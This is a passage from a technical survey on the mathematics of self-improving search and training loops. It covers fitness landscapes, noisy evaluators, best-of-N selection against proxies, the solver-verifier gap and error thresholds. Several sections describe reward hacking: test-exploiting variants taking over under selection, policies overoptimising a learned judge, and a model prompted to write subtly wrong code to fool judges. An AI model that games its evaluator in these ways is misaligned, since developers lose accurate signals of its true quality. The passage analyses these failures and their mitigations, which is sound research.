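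The result depends on the assumption that selection uses only an average score. The kind of score also matters. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (Feldman, 2010) measures performance by squared error and finds a large class of algorithms that improve without setbacks. Feldman took this as evidence that evolvability is more versatile than the few earlier examples had suggested.

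### Flat landscapes and repeated starts

Biologists face the two-landscape problem with genes, since a new function may bring no advantage until most of the sequence is in place. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, model a gene as a sequence of $L$ letters from an alphabet of four. Mutations arise rarely and either spread through the population or vanish before the next one arrives. The target consists of every sequence that differs from some central sequence in at most a fraction $c$ of positions, and outside it the landscape is flat. For long sequences, Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the expected discovery time $T$, counted in mutations that spread, satisfies

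$$T \ge 2^{\frac{3-4c}{16}L\,\log_2\frac{6}{3+4c}} \;\text{ if } c < \tfrac34, \qquad T = O(L^2) \;\text{ if } c \ge \tfrac34.$$

The threshold comes from counting mutations. A sequence with $i$ wrong letters has $i$ mutations that correct a wrong letter and $3(L-i)$ that change a correct letter to a wrong one. The two numbers are equal when three quarters of the letters are wrong, which is also the average for a random sequence. A sequence with fewer wrong letters tends to drift away from the centre, so the exponential bound holds even for a search that starts a few steps from the target.

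The proven bound is loose. For $L = 1000$ and $c = 1/2$ it guarantees only about 90,000 steps, whereas an extrapolation from calculations for short sequences gives about $10^{65}$:

| Target width $c$ | $L = 100$ | $L = 1000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | $1.0 \cdot 10^{18}$ | $5.9 \cdot 10^{170}$ |
| 1/2 | $7.4 \cdot 10^{7}$ | $1.3 \cdot 10^{65}$ |
| 3/4 | 183 | 2,666 |

Bacteria have had at most about $10^{14}$ generations. Even $10^{24}$ independent searches, each running for that many generations, would together have less than a $10^{-26}$ chance of finding the target in the middle row at $L = 1000$. Scattering $m$ targets at random doesn't necessarily help, because the expected search time is still likely to be at least $e^{2(3/4-c)^2L}/m$.

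The result depends on the landscape being flat. If each correct letter multiplies fitness by $r$ across the whole landscape, the time becomes polynomial once $c(1 + r^{N-1}/3) \ge 1$, where $N$ is the population size. With a 1% advantage per letter, a population of 100 can efficiently find only targets with $c$ above about 0.53, while a population of 1,000 can find targets with $c$ as low as 0.00014. In the smaller population, slightly worse mutants often take over by chance. The mutate-and-keep algorithm avoids this because it rejects every worse copy. But if the slope begins closer to the centre than $3L/4$, the time remains exponential because the population must first drift to it.

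Chatterjee and colleagues propose a "regeneration process" that avoids exponential search time. Some mechanism, such as gene duplication, keeps producing starting sequences that are only $k$ mutations from the target. At each step the chance of moving closer is at least $1/(4L)$, so an attempt succeeds within $k$ mutations with probability at least $(4L)^{-k}$. After $L(4L)^k$ attempts, the chance that all have failed is at most $e^{-L}$. The number of attempts is polynomial in $L$ as long as $k$ stays fixed. The repeated starts are necessary because most individual attempts drift away from the target, and a single search has an exponential expected time even when it starts nearby.

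Software makes regeneration easy, because a loop can copy a working program exactly and return to it after every failure. The distance $k$ then matters most. For a sequence of length 1,000, the average number of attempts is at most 16 million for $k = 2$ and 64 billion for $k = 3$. A loop can feasibly find two changes that only help in combination if each test takes very little compute, but not if it runs a long benchmark on each variant.

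### Uphill paths that are too long

Search can also be slow when an improvement is available at every step. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) uses the NK model to challenge the common assumption among biologists that a population on a fixed landscape soon reaches a local peak, a sequence that no single change improves. In this model, each of $n$ positions adds to fitness by an amount that depends on its own state and the states of $K$ others. With $K = 0$ the positions are independent, as in OneMax, and a string of bits needs at most $n$ improving changes to reach the peak.

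For $K \ge 2$, he proves that finding a local peak is PLS-complete. PLS (polynomial local search) is the class of problems that ask for a local optimum and let a computer quickly check whether any neighbour is better. A complete problem is as hard as any in the class. It follows, without further assumptions, that some of these landscapes have starting points from which every path of single improving changes is exponentially long. If some PLS problems have no polynomial-time solution, as most complexity theorists believe, then no evolutionary process can reach a local peak in polynomial time on every landscape with $K = 2$, even if it sometimes accepts worse variants.

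These worst cases don't establish how common such landscapes are. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) describes a simulator, built for a later paper of Kaznatcheev's, that can run populations on both easy and hard examples.

Such a path can also look like a plateau. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the path has exponentially many steps, the average gain per step is exponentially small, and most of these gains would be too small to measure with a test suite of a few hundred tasks.

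### Programs that mutate programs

A coding agent can change its own code in many places with one instruction, so bit flips describe its changes poorly. Gregory Chaitin's metabiology allows such changes. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) describes its organism as a program and a mutation as a randomly chosen program that takes the organism as input and outputs the next organism. One of Chaitin's goals for the organism is to approximate $\Omega$, the sum of $2^{-|p|}$ over all programs $p$ that eventually halt, where $|p|$ is the length of $p$ in bits. No algorithm can compute all the digits of $\Omega$, so a better approximation always exists.

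*On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (2011) compares Chaitin's three kinds of search by the number of mutations $T_N$ needed to reach an organism of $N$ bits. Exhaustive search tries every organism without building on earlier ones, directed search picks the best mutations in the best order, and cumulative search picks mutations at random but keeps each improvement:

$$T_N^{\text{exhaustive}} \sim 2^N, \qquad T_N^{\text{directed}} \sim N, \qquad N^2 \lesssim T_N^{\text{cumulative}} \lesssim N^3.$$

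For $N = 100$, ignoring constants, the search time is about $10^{30}$ for exhaustive search, 100 for directed search, and between ten thousand and a million for random mutation with selection. The last is much closer to directed search than to exhaustive search.

A random program may run forever, so the model relies on a halting oracle, an imaginary device that identifies such programs in advance, which no algorithm can do in general. A real loop has to impose a time limit instead. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) reports a version by Abrahão with limited running times, in which organisms reach $n$ bits of time-bounded complexity after about $n^2(\log n)^2$ mutations. However, this figure counts only mutations, and running each mutation can take far longer than flipping a bit.

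### When a language model proposes the edits

Chatterjee and colleagues' exponential bound assumes blind mutation, so it doesn't apply to a language model that can predict which edits are likely to help. The regeneration argument still applies, with the model's own chance of success per attempt in place of $(4L)^{-k}$. When only the full solution scores, the search time depends on how much information the model already has about the answer. The model may produce the answer on its first attempt if the problem resembles its training data. If it has no information about where the answer lies, any method needs at least about half of $2^{100}$ trials on average.

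Feldman's equivalence applies to a model that receives only average scores and has no other knowledge of the target. A model that reads individual failures has more information, and in principle it could solve the parity problem by writing a short program to solve the linear equations. This helps only if the model uses the failures, and there was no detectable sign that the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits did.

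Kaznatcheev's exponentially long paths consist of single changes, so a model that changes many positions at once may skip most of the path. Kaznatcheev's broader claim about all evolutionary processes still holds in the worst case, because a loop that makes polynomially many calls to a fixed model is a polynomial-time procedure. Chaitin's comparison suggests that informed edits should fall between random and directed search, but it contains no theorem about them.

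Runtime analysis of such loops has barely begun. In the position paper *Scaling LLM Agents Requires Asymptotic Analysis with LLM Primitives*, Meyerson and Qiu (2025) give a calculation that they describe as intentionally loose. A solution has $k$ blocks, its score is the number of correct blocks, and a model that rewrites a block has a 50% chance of getting it right. If the model rewrites the whole solution each time, it must get every block right in the same attempt, which takes $2^k$ attempts on average. If it rewrites one block at a time and keeps the correct ones, it needs about $2k$. For 20 blocks, that is about a million full rewrites compared with 40 small edits. The gap depends on knowing where each block begins and ends, and on the model redoing correct blocks during a full rewrite. Current models can often leave correct blocks unchanged, so the calculation probably overstates the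 number of full rewrites needed.

Fackeldey and Schütte's bound is more rigorous and covers any generator that meets its conditions, but they tested it on OneMax with a simple statistical model that learns how often each bit is on in the best strings so far. For 40 bits, with 40 proposals per round, the model found the solution in an average of 9.3 rounds. That is about 370 proposals, close to the 400 that $e\,n\ln n$ gives for mutate-and-keep, so most of the reduction in rounds came from making proposals in parallel. Learning from the last five rounds' best strings instead of only the latest ones raised the average to 18.1 rounds, and learning from the entire history raised it to 69.2, because old strings shifted the proposals back towards weaker solutions.

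To apply the bound to a language model, researchers would need to estimate $q_k$, for example by taking programs with the same score, sampling many edits of each, and counting how many raise the score. The estimate has to cover the program that is hardest to improve at each level, and a bias towards familiar structures, like the one Gurkan and colleagues found, could make $q_k$ very small for some programs. *On the Convergence of Large Language Model Optimizer for Black-Box Network Management* (2025) takes a related approach. It models a language-model optimiser for wireless networks as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one, and studies its convergence, which can be very slow.

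*A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) found that three language models did worse than classical evolutionary algorithms on problems with continuous variables, and fell further behind as the number of variables grew. Of 180 runs, 22 stagnated. Each run made 200 model calls and took 12 to 30 minutes on average, compared with a few seconds for the classical methods. The survey attributes the models' poorer results mainly to their weakness at numerical search, so the gap may not carry over to code.

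A good first attempt doesn't guarantee a good search either. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) compared models' scores before and after evolutionary search. The correlation was between 0.47 and 0.49 on two bin-packing tasks, but −0.07 on a task where models had to recover an oscillator's equation. Theory gives some reason to expect this, since the remaining search time depends on the chance of improving the current solution as well as on its score. *First Steps Toward a Runtime Analysis When Starting With a Good Solution* (2025) analysed several evolutionary algorithms that start near the optimum of the OneMax benchmark, and suggested that there may be better ways to exploit such a start that are still undiscovered.

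## Selection by an imperfect evaluator

The search times above assume that scores are correct, but most evaluators make mistakes. A test suite can miss a bug, and a language model acting as judge can prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. Suppose every variant is either good or bad, and a share $p$ of them is good. The evaluator accepts good variants at rate $t$ and bad ones at rate $f$, and only accepted variants survive. The good share among the survivors is

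$$p' = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{t}{f}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If an evaluator accepts good variants at rate $t$ and bad ones at rate $f$, one round of selection multiplies the odds of a good variant by $t/f$, so it helps only if $t$ exceeds $f$. With a starting good share of $p = 0.2$, $t = 0.7$ and $f = 0.4$, the evaluator accepts $0.14 + 0.32 = 0.46$ of the population, and $0.14/0.46 \approx 0.304$ of the survivors are good. Swapping the two rates lowers the good share to 0.125. When the rates are equal, it stays at 0.2 however many variants the loop tests.

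Small advantages compound over many rounds. In the first example, the evaluator rejects 30% of good variants and accepts 40% of bad ones. If those rates stay the same and survivors copy themselves exactly, the share of good variants still reaches 80% after five rounds and 98.5% after ten.

The threshold $t = f$ is the same as $J = 0$ from the first section, since $J = t - f$. But how much a round raises the good share depends on the ratio of the two rates, not their difference. An evaluator with rates 0.9 and 0.6 and another with rates 0.35 and 0.05 both have $J = 0.3$. Starting from $p = 0.2$, the lenient one raises the good share to 0.27 and the strict one raises it to 0.64. The strict evaluator rejects most good variants and accepts only 11% of all variants, compared with 66% for the lenient one. This is worthwhile when new variants take few resources to produce.

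### Noisy rewards in training

The same threshold appears when a loop changes a model's weights. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a question, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. Cai and others analysed noisy checkers in this setting in 2025, and *Rate or Fate?* then derived an equation of motion for GRPO, a common training method that compares each answer with the others given to the same question. If $b$ is the probability of a wrong answer, then

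$$\frac{db}{ds} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(b)}\,b^2(1-b)^2,$$

where $s$ is training time, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(b)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except $J$ is positive, which explains the phase transition at $J = 0$. As long as $J$ is positive, noise changes how long learning takes but not where it ends. The delay can be large. With a checker that never rejects a right answer, $b$ eventually shrinks like $1/s^2$, so cutting errors tenfold takes about three times as much training. If the checker rejects some right answers, $b$ shrinks only like $1/s$, and the same cut takes ten times as much.

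To test the threshold, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Python programming tasks and added errors to the rewards. Accuracy on separate problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. But the added errors were drawn at fixed rates, while a real test suite repeats its errors, because a faulty program that passes for lack of a test will pass every time.

Repeated errors can reverse the outcome. Suppose that 20% of the variants are good and pass at a rate of 0.7, 79% are ordinary bad variants that pass at 0.39, and 1% exploit a hole in the tests and pass at 0.95. The average pass rate of bad variants is still about 0.4, so $J$ starts at 0.3, as before. But selection multiplies each group by its own pass rate, so the group with the highest rate eventually becomes the majority. The good share climbs to 70% after six rounds, drops below half by the tenth,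 and is down to 4% after twenty. The equation for $J$ still holds, since $J$ turns negative as the exploit spreads, but a value of $J$ measured at the start doesn't guarantee the outcome.

Selection also can't create good variants. If $p$ is zero, the odds of a good variant are zero, and multiplying them by any factor leaves them at zero. *Rate or Fate?* makes the same point about training, where a model that never answers a question correctly gives the checker nothing to reward.

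### Choosing the best of N

Many evaluators give a score instead of a verdict, and the loop keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ candidates. The evaluator's score is then a proxy for the true one. Put both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, call the true score $G$ and the proxy $P$, and let $r$ be their correlation. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove that if the two scores follow a joint normal distribution, choosing by the proxy yields $r$ times the gain from choosing by the true score. Their proof splits the true score into a part that the proxy captures and a part that it misses:

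$$G = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is independent of $P$. The choice depends only on $P$, so $Z$ still averages zero for the chosen candidate, and

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{chosen}}] = r\,\mathbb{E}[\max(P_1,\dots,P_N)].$$

The best of 16 candidates lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting with a proxy with $r = 0.5$ gains 0.88 standard deviations. Drawing more candidates makes up the difference slowly, because the expected maximum grows only like $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. With $r = 0.5$, it takes about 31 candidates to match the best of 4 chosen by an exact evaluator, and roughly 2,700 to match the best of 16.

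The rule is exact only for normally distributed scores. Reddy M and Karmakar preregistered a prediction that it would hold in other cases, but some results fell below what the rule predicted and others exceeded it. In a search over about ten billion short artificial programs, one proxy had a correlation of about 0.5 with the true score, but its picks from 4,096 candidates achieved only 0.32 of what an exact evaluator's picks achieved. Language models judging real code had a correlation of only 0.12, yet their picks from 32 candidates achieved 0.74 of what an exact evaluator's did. Choosing the best candidate depends only on the ranking, and mostly on the top of it, so a judge whose scores match the true scores poorly overall can still rank good programs first. A revised rule based on ranks predicted the language models' results with a median error of 4% on 21 programming problems. It was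 less accurate on the artificial programs, where the proxy's errors were related to features of the code.

### Why the proxy gets worse

A loop that repeatedly selects on a proxy lowers the proxy's correlation with quality, partly for statistical reasons. Suppose that correlation is $r = 0.7$ and the loop keeps the top quarter of variants by proxy score. The survivors have similar proxy scores, but the part of quality that the proxy misses varies as much as before, so the correlation among them is only about 0.43. New mutations can restore some of the spread in proxy scores, but the next round starts with a less informative score.

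This effect alone can slow progress but can't reverse it, because in the normal model more selection never hurts as long as $r$ is positive. Progress reverses only if the proxy badly overrates some variants, like the exploit in the earlier example, and the search runs long enough to find them. Leo Gao and others showed this in 2023 by optimising against a fixed reward model. Its score kept rising while true quality peaked and then fell.

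Reddy M and Karmakar reproduced the pattern with programs made of four commands. The true score was the share of eight test cases a program passed when run. The proxy was a simple statistical model that counted commands and pairs of commands without running the program. As $N$ grew from 1 to 2,048, selecting by the true score raised its average from 0.08 to 0.83. When programs were selected by the proxy, the average true score peaked near $N = 512$ and then fell to 0.10, although the proxy score kept rising.

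The fall did not recur in the larger space of ten billion programs, where results with the same kind of proxy levelled off at about 0.19 and results with a stronger one were still improving at $N = 4{,}096$. Compared with an exact evaluator, both proxies produced smaller and smaller gains from extra candidates. How badly a proxy fails under selection pressure therefore depends on the proxy and the task, and nobody has a formula for when levelling off turns into decline.

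They also tested two language models as judges of Python code that could be checked with a third party's tests. As the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32, the weaker judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, went from earning 0.84 of the attainable reward to 0.73. The stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, went from 0.86 to 0.82, a drop that could be due to chance. A model told to write subtly wrong code failed to fool the judges, mostly because its code was correct. But selection can find bad programs even when no one is trying to deceive the judge, because some ordinary attempts are greatly overrated. On 13% of the problems where candidates differed in quality, the weaker judge gave at least one nearly worthless program a score of 0.8 or more.

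### The Variance Inequality

Even an evaluator that is right on average can mislead a loop if its individual scores are noisy. Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, gives a condition under which training on noisy scores still improves a model. Let $F$ be the model's true capability and $g$ the gradient of $F$, meaning the direction in which a small change of weights raises $F$ fastest. The loop doesn't know $g$ and moves in an estimated direction

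$$\hat g = \rho\, g + \xi_G + \xi_V + \text{bias}.$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\rho$ | how far the evaluator's scores push the model in the right direction |
| $\xi_G$ | generation noise, from the random choice of tasks and answers |
| $\xi_V$ | evaluation noise, from random errors in the scores |
| bias | errors that point the same way every time |

A step of size $\eta$ raises $F$ by about $\eta\rho\|g\|^2$ if $F$ is a straight slope. But $F$ curves, and a step that is too long can overshoot. If $L$ is an upper limit on the curvature, the loss from overshooting is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 L$ times the average squared length of $\hat g$. Chojecki treats the bias as negligible and the noise terms as uncorrelated, so this squared length is $\rho^2\|g\|^2$ plus the two noise variances. The gain exceeds the largest possible loss when

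$$\rho > \frac{\eta L}{2}\left(\rho^2 + \frac{1}{\mathrm{SNR}_G} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{SNR}_V}\right),$$

where each signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is $\|g\|^2$ divided by the variance of that noise. This is the Variance Inequality.

For example, let $\rho = 0.5$ and $\eta L = 0.1$, and suppose the variance is $5\|g\|^2$ for generation noise and $10\|g\|^2$ for evaluation noise. The right side is $0.05 \times (0.25 + 5 + 10) = 0.76$, which is more than 0.5, so the theorem gives no guarantee. An exact evaluator would lower the right side to 0.26. Averaging ten judges with independent errors would cut the evaluation noise to a tenth and give 0.31. Halving the step size would give 0.38. Any of these changes restores the guarantee. The two kinds of noise enter the inequality in the same way, but Chojecki advises builders to strengthen the evaluator instead of the generator because, in practice, tests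 and extra judges can reduce evaluation noise, whereas a generator has to vary its answers to explore.

The inequality is a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. It assumes the worst curvature in every direction, so a loop that violates it may still improve. This matters for what Chojecki calls the Hallucination Barrier. He argues that when a model judges its own answers, evaluation is as noisy as generation, the inequality usually fails, and the expected gain is near zero or negative. The last step doesn't follow, because failing a sufficient condition predicts nothing. One of his own corollaries points the other way: for any positive $\rho$, small enough steps improve the model on average, however large the noise. Noise of this kind slows the loop down without stopping it, much as in *Rate or Fate?*

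The loop can stop if $\rho$ falls to zero or if bias overwhelms the signal. Chojecki suggests, as a heuristic without proof, that $\rho$ declines in proportion to how far training has moved the weights, as the model learns to exploit its evaluator. Bias is a particular danger when a model judges itself, because whatever led it to give a wrong answer may also lead it to accept that answer. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that bias is negligible.

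### One model as solver and evaluator

When the model is its own judge, $t$ and $f$ become properties of the model. The hope behind such loops is that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this hope into a quantity they could measure. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had the model judge each answer once, threw out those it rated poorly, and compared accuracy before and after. They call the difference the generation-verification gap. In the notation used above it is the gain from one round,

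$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{pt+(1-p)f},$$

which was 0.104 in the first example. The gap disappears if the model can't tell right answers from wrong ones ($t = f$), if it never gets the question right ($p = 0$), or if it always does ($p = 1$).

Song and colleagues measured the gap in Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had not been further trained for chat. The models judged answers in several ways, such as giving a verdict of correct or incorrect, reasoning before giving a score from 1 to 10, and having answers compete in pairs. On two sets of mathematics problems, most medium-sized and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before scoring, while the smallest had almost none. Combining the methods also increased the gap. When Qwen-2 72B kept only answers that passed three different checks, the gap was 3.7 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the best single check. The checks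 made partly different mistakes, so fewer wrong answers passed all three.

Some tasks showed no gap. On 3,610 trivia questions, no Qwen-2 model gained as much as one point of accuracy by judging its own answers, although the largest model answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues reasoned that a model that doesn't know a fact can't use it to check an answer either.

The Sudoku results were more surprising, because most models gained nothing from filtering, even though solving a large grid is far harder for a computer than checking a solution. The test used 288 small 4-by-4 puzzles, and most models could not reliably check a finished grid. The few that could, such as Qwen-2 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, gained a lot. Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 9% to 26%, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 3.6. A task that is easy to check in theory can therefore still be hard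 for a particular model to check. The researchers suspect that the models had seen many examples of checked mathematics in training but few of checked Sudoku grids.

They then repeated the loop, training four Qwen-1.5 models on the answers each had accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar pace for models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights. With the simple correct-or-incorrect verdict, it did so in one round. Some of the early improvement came from learning the required answer format rather than from better reasoning, which is why the two smaller models gained more in the first round than filtering could explain.

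The models also lost variety. After training, a model was more likely to solve a problem in one or a few attempts but less likely to solve it at least once in many. This may be because, under the odds rule, repeated rounds push $p$ towards 1 on questions where the model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Where it accepts a wrong answer more often, they push $p$ towards 0, and rare right answers disappear. The gap closes in both cases, but the model learns only in the first. Song and colleagues offer a similar possible explanation for the levelling off.

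### How fast the gap closes

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, proposed equations for this levelling off. Instead of accuracy they track uncertainty, which is low when the model gives its answers a high probability. $U_s$ is the average uncertainty of the solver's ordinary answers, and $U_v$ is that of the answers it picks after judging 16 candidates. The solver-verifier gap is $G = U_s - U_v$. The model trains on the picked answers, and both uncertainties fall at speeds proportional to the gap:

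$$\frac{dU_s}{ds} = -\alpha k G, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{ds} = -\beta k G.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $dG/ds = -k(\alpha-\beta)G$. The solution is

$$G(s) = G_0\,e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)s},$$

so the gap decays exponentially if $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, that is, if the solver improves faster than the evaluator. Adding up the solver's progress over the whole run gives

$$U_s(0) - U_s(\infty) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\,G_0.$$

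The total gain is proportional to the initial gap. (The full model lets the process stop at a small leftover gap, and then the gain is proportional to the part of $G_0$ above it.)

Suppose the solver starts at 60 and the evaluator at 40, with $\alpha k = 0.3$ and $\beta k = 0.1$ per epoch, an epoch being one pass through the training questions. The gap shrinks at a rate of 0.2 per epoch:

| Epoch | Solver uncertainty | Evaluator uncertainty | Gap |
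|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 5 | 41.0 | 33.7 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 34.1 | 31.4 | 2.7 |
| Limit | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The solver gains 30 in total, more than the initial gap of 20, because the evaluator also improves and stays ahead for a while. Starting the evaluator at 50 would halve both the initial gap and the total gain.

The loop levels off because Sun and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, meaning that practice improves the solver faster than the evaluator. If the evaluator improved faster, the same equations would predict an exponentially growing gap and self-amplifying improvement. Since the levelling off is built into the assumption, the useful question is how well its predicted shape matches real training.

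The experiments used four small models, three from Microsoft's Phi family and one Llama, trained for ten epochs, mainly on mathematics problems. Exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in Phi-4-mini's uncertainty in all four of its mathematics settings, and also fitted the other models well. Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the training questions rose from 30% to 45% on one set of problems and from 73% to 89% on an easier one.

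A good fit to a smooth, flattening curve is weak support for the mechanism, however, because many other curves flatten too. Training also lowers uncertainty by design, because it minimises the uncertainty of the picked answers. The gap is almost certain to be positive at the start, because the method picks the answer with the lowest uncertainty per token (a word or piece of a word) from those that pass the judge.

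Lower uncertainty doesn't always mean better answers. In most runs accuracy rose as uncertainty fell, but in some runs of Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini on the harder problems, accuracy fell along with uncertainty after several epochs. The authors think the models were becoming surer of wrong answers. On the easier problems, Llama-3.2-3B's picked answers became less accurate than its ordinary ones after eight epochs.

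The model also predicts, oddly, that a solver can end up better by starting out worse. If the solver in the example started at 70 instead of 60, with the evaluator still at 40, the gap would be 30 and the gain 45, so it would finish at 25. In practice, the constants change with the starting point. Sun and colleagues' fits gave $\alpha = 146$ for a lightly trained model and 16 for a fully trained one. The equations can extrapolate a run from its first few epochs, but they can't yet predict the ceiling of a new model.

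Later work revises this account for facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as a fictional cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight models from four families on sentences stating them. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it, but this gap usually closed once both abilities were strong. When training moved on to other material, the models soon could no longer produce the facts but still recognised many of them. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar sequence on real data, with stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers representing facts that appear often, sometimes and rarely on the web.

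The near-zero gap on trivia in *Mind the Gap* may therefore depend on how often the models had seen the facts. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, half of them correct, while Song and colleagues had each model judge its own. The difference matters for a self-evolving loop because selection can't help a model that recognises the right answer but never produces it ($p = 0$). After Davidson and colleagues replaced some facts with new versions, the models gave the new answer, but when asked to check, they accepted the old one too. Such an evaluator has $t$ close to $f$ and can't filter out outdated answers.

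### Tests and proof checkers

An external check changes these predictions because its errors don't come from the model. A proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, so $f = 0$, and a single round removes every wrong answer. The gap then remains as long as the solver gets some answers right and others wrong. A loop in which the model judges its own answers levels off when the model can no longer tell good answers from bad ones, but a loop with an exact check should level off only when the model never solves any of the remaining problems. In the Variance Inequality, an exact check removes the evaluation noise but not the generation noise. Chojecki puts AlphaZero in this category, since the rules of Go decide every game without error and the system reached superhuman play by training against itself.

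A judge that is better but still inexact helps less than an exact one. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the self-picked answers with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. Compared with self-training alone, accuracy on the harder problems rose by about 1 point for Phi-4-mini and 3 points for Llama-3.2-3B. On the easier problems, Phi-4-mini gained almost nothing and Llama got slightly worse. The small models had already reached about 89% on these problems on their own, and DeepSeek-V3 scored only 91%. Adding the outside answers early or late in training made little difference, as their theory predicts.

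Checking every variant exactly is often impractical, but checking a few can be enough to keep a proxy useful. In the small program search, Reddy M and Karmakar ran the 32 programs that the proxy scored highest out of every 512, then retrained the proxy on the results. Over ten rounds, the true score of the chosen programs rose from 0.15 to 0.31, while with a fixed proxy it fell to 0.13. Checking 150 programs that the proxy scored highly improved it more than checking 1,500 random ones, because the high scorers included the overrated programs that selection was about to spread. On real code this advantage disappeared, apparently because the proxy was so weak that checking its high scorers revealed little.

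Training a model's weights with GRPO produced the same effect. With a fixed learned judge, the judge's scores rose while the reward from running the programs fell by 90%. Retraining the judge on a 10% stream of execution results left the model with six times as much real reward as the fixed judge did. It also beat retraining the judge on the same budget with labels from a language model, so the gain came from the execution results and not just from updating the judge. Rescaling a judge's scores to make them more accurate on average can't produce this gain, because it leaves the ranking, and so the choice, unchanged.

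External checks cover only what someone has specified. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, and passing a test suite doesn't show that a program works in cases the suite leaves out. No formal check yet exists for a claim such as "this drug target is promising", and the nearest substitute is a slow and costly experiment. In such fields a loop has to rely on a proxy between experiments, and how far it can safely go depends on how quickly selection comes to favor candidates that the proxy overrates.

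## Errors carried from one generation to the next

Even an exact evaluator can't preserve a good variant if copying spoils it faster than selection multiplies it. The biochemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit in 1971 for molecules that copy themselves. Take a best sequence of length $L$ that makes $s$ copies for every one that a competitor makes, and suppose that copying changes each site with probability $u$, independently of the others. A copy is exact only if all $L$ sites come through unchanged, which has probability $Q = (1-u)^L$. If $x$ is the best sequence's share of the population, its share in the next generation is

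$$x' = \frac{sQx}{sx + (1-x)}.$$

(This ignores the rare mutation that turns another sequence back into the best one.) When $x$ is small, the denominator is close to 1, so the share grows only if

$$s(1-u)^L > 1, \qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad u < \frac{\ln s}{L}.$$

For $s = 10$ and $L = 100$, the error-rate limit is about 2.3%. Below the limit, the best sequence settles at a share of $(sQ-1)/(s-1)$, which is 30% at an error rate of 1% and 4% at 2%. At 2.5% it dies out, even though it still reproduces ten times as fast as everything else, because the transmission term in the Price equation outweighs the selection term. Doubling the sequence length halves the limit. To double the limit at the same length, $s$ must rise from 10 to 100.

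A population can also cross its threshold without making more errors. *Genomic mutation rates that neutralize adaptive evolution and natural selection* (2012) shows that the tolerable mutation rate falls as beneficial mutations become rarer. The error rate an agent can tolerate may similarly fall as the agent improves, since fewer edits are likely to help it.

Eigen's formula describes a very large population. A small population can lose its best members by chance even when its mutation rate is below the error threshold, and without back-mutation it never regains them. Biologists call this Muller's ratchet. Baake and Gabriel's *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift* treats it separately from the error threshold.

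### The threshold in search algorithms

Per Kristian Lehre proved a counterpart for evolutionary algorithms in 2010, and *Lower Bounds for Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms via Negative Multiplicative Drift* (Doerr, 2020) gave a simpler proof with explicit numbers. One algorithm the theorem covers has $\mu$ parents. It makes $\lambda$ mutated copies of randomly chosen parents, discards all the parents, and keeps the best $\mu$ copies as the new parents. A parent whose copies all survive selection leaves about $\lambda/\mu$ of them, so this ratio takes the place of $s$. At the usual mutation rate of $1/n$ per bit, a copy of an $n$-bit string is exact with probability about $1/e$. The threshold is therefore $\lambda/\mu = e \approx 2.72$, and below it the search time grows exponentially with $n$.

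With $\lambda = 2\mu$ and 500 bits, Eigen's product is $2 \times 0.37 = 0.74$, which is below the threshold of 1. Doerr proves that this algorithm needs more than 13 million trials on OneMax. The mutate-and-keep algorithm from the section on search time needs only about 8,400 at the same mutation rate, because it keeps the parent whenever the copy is worse. Lowering the mutation rate also helps. The example uses 0.2% per bit, and the limit for $\lambda = 2\mu$ is $\ln 2/500$, or 0.14%.

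*The Efficiency Threshold for the Offspring Population Size of the (μ,λ) EA* (2019) shows that when the parent population size $\mu$ is large enough, the algorithm solves OneMax in about $n \log n$ generations with any offspring population size $\lambda$ of at least $e\mu$. Close to this threshold, a small population still fails because its best members tend to die out by chance before they produce anything better.

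### Copying errors in agents

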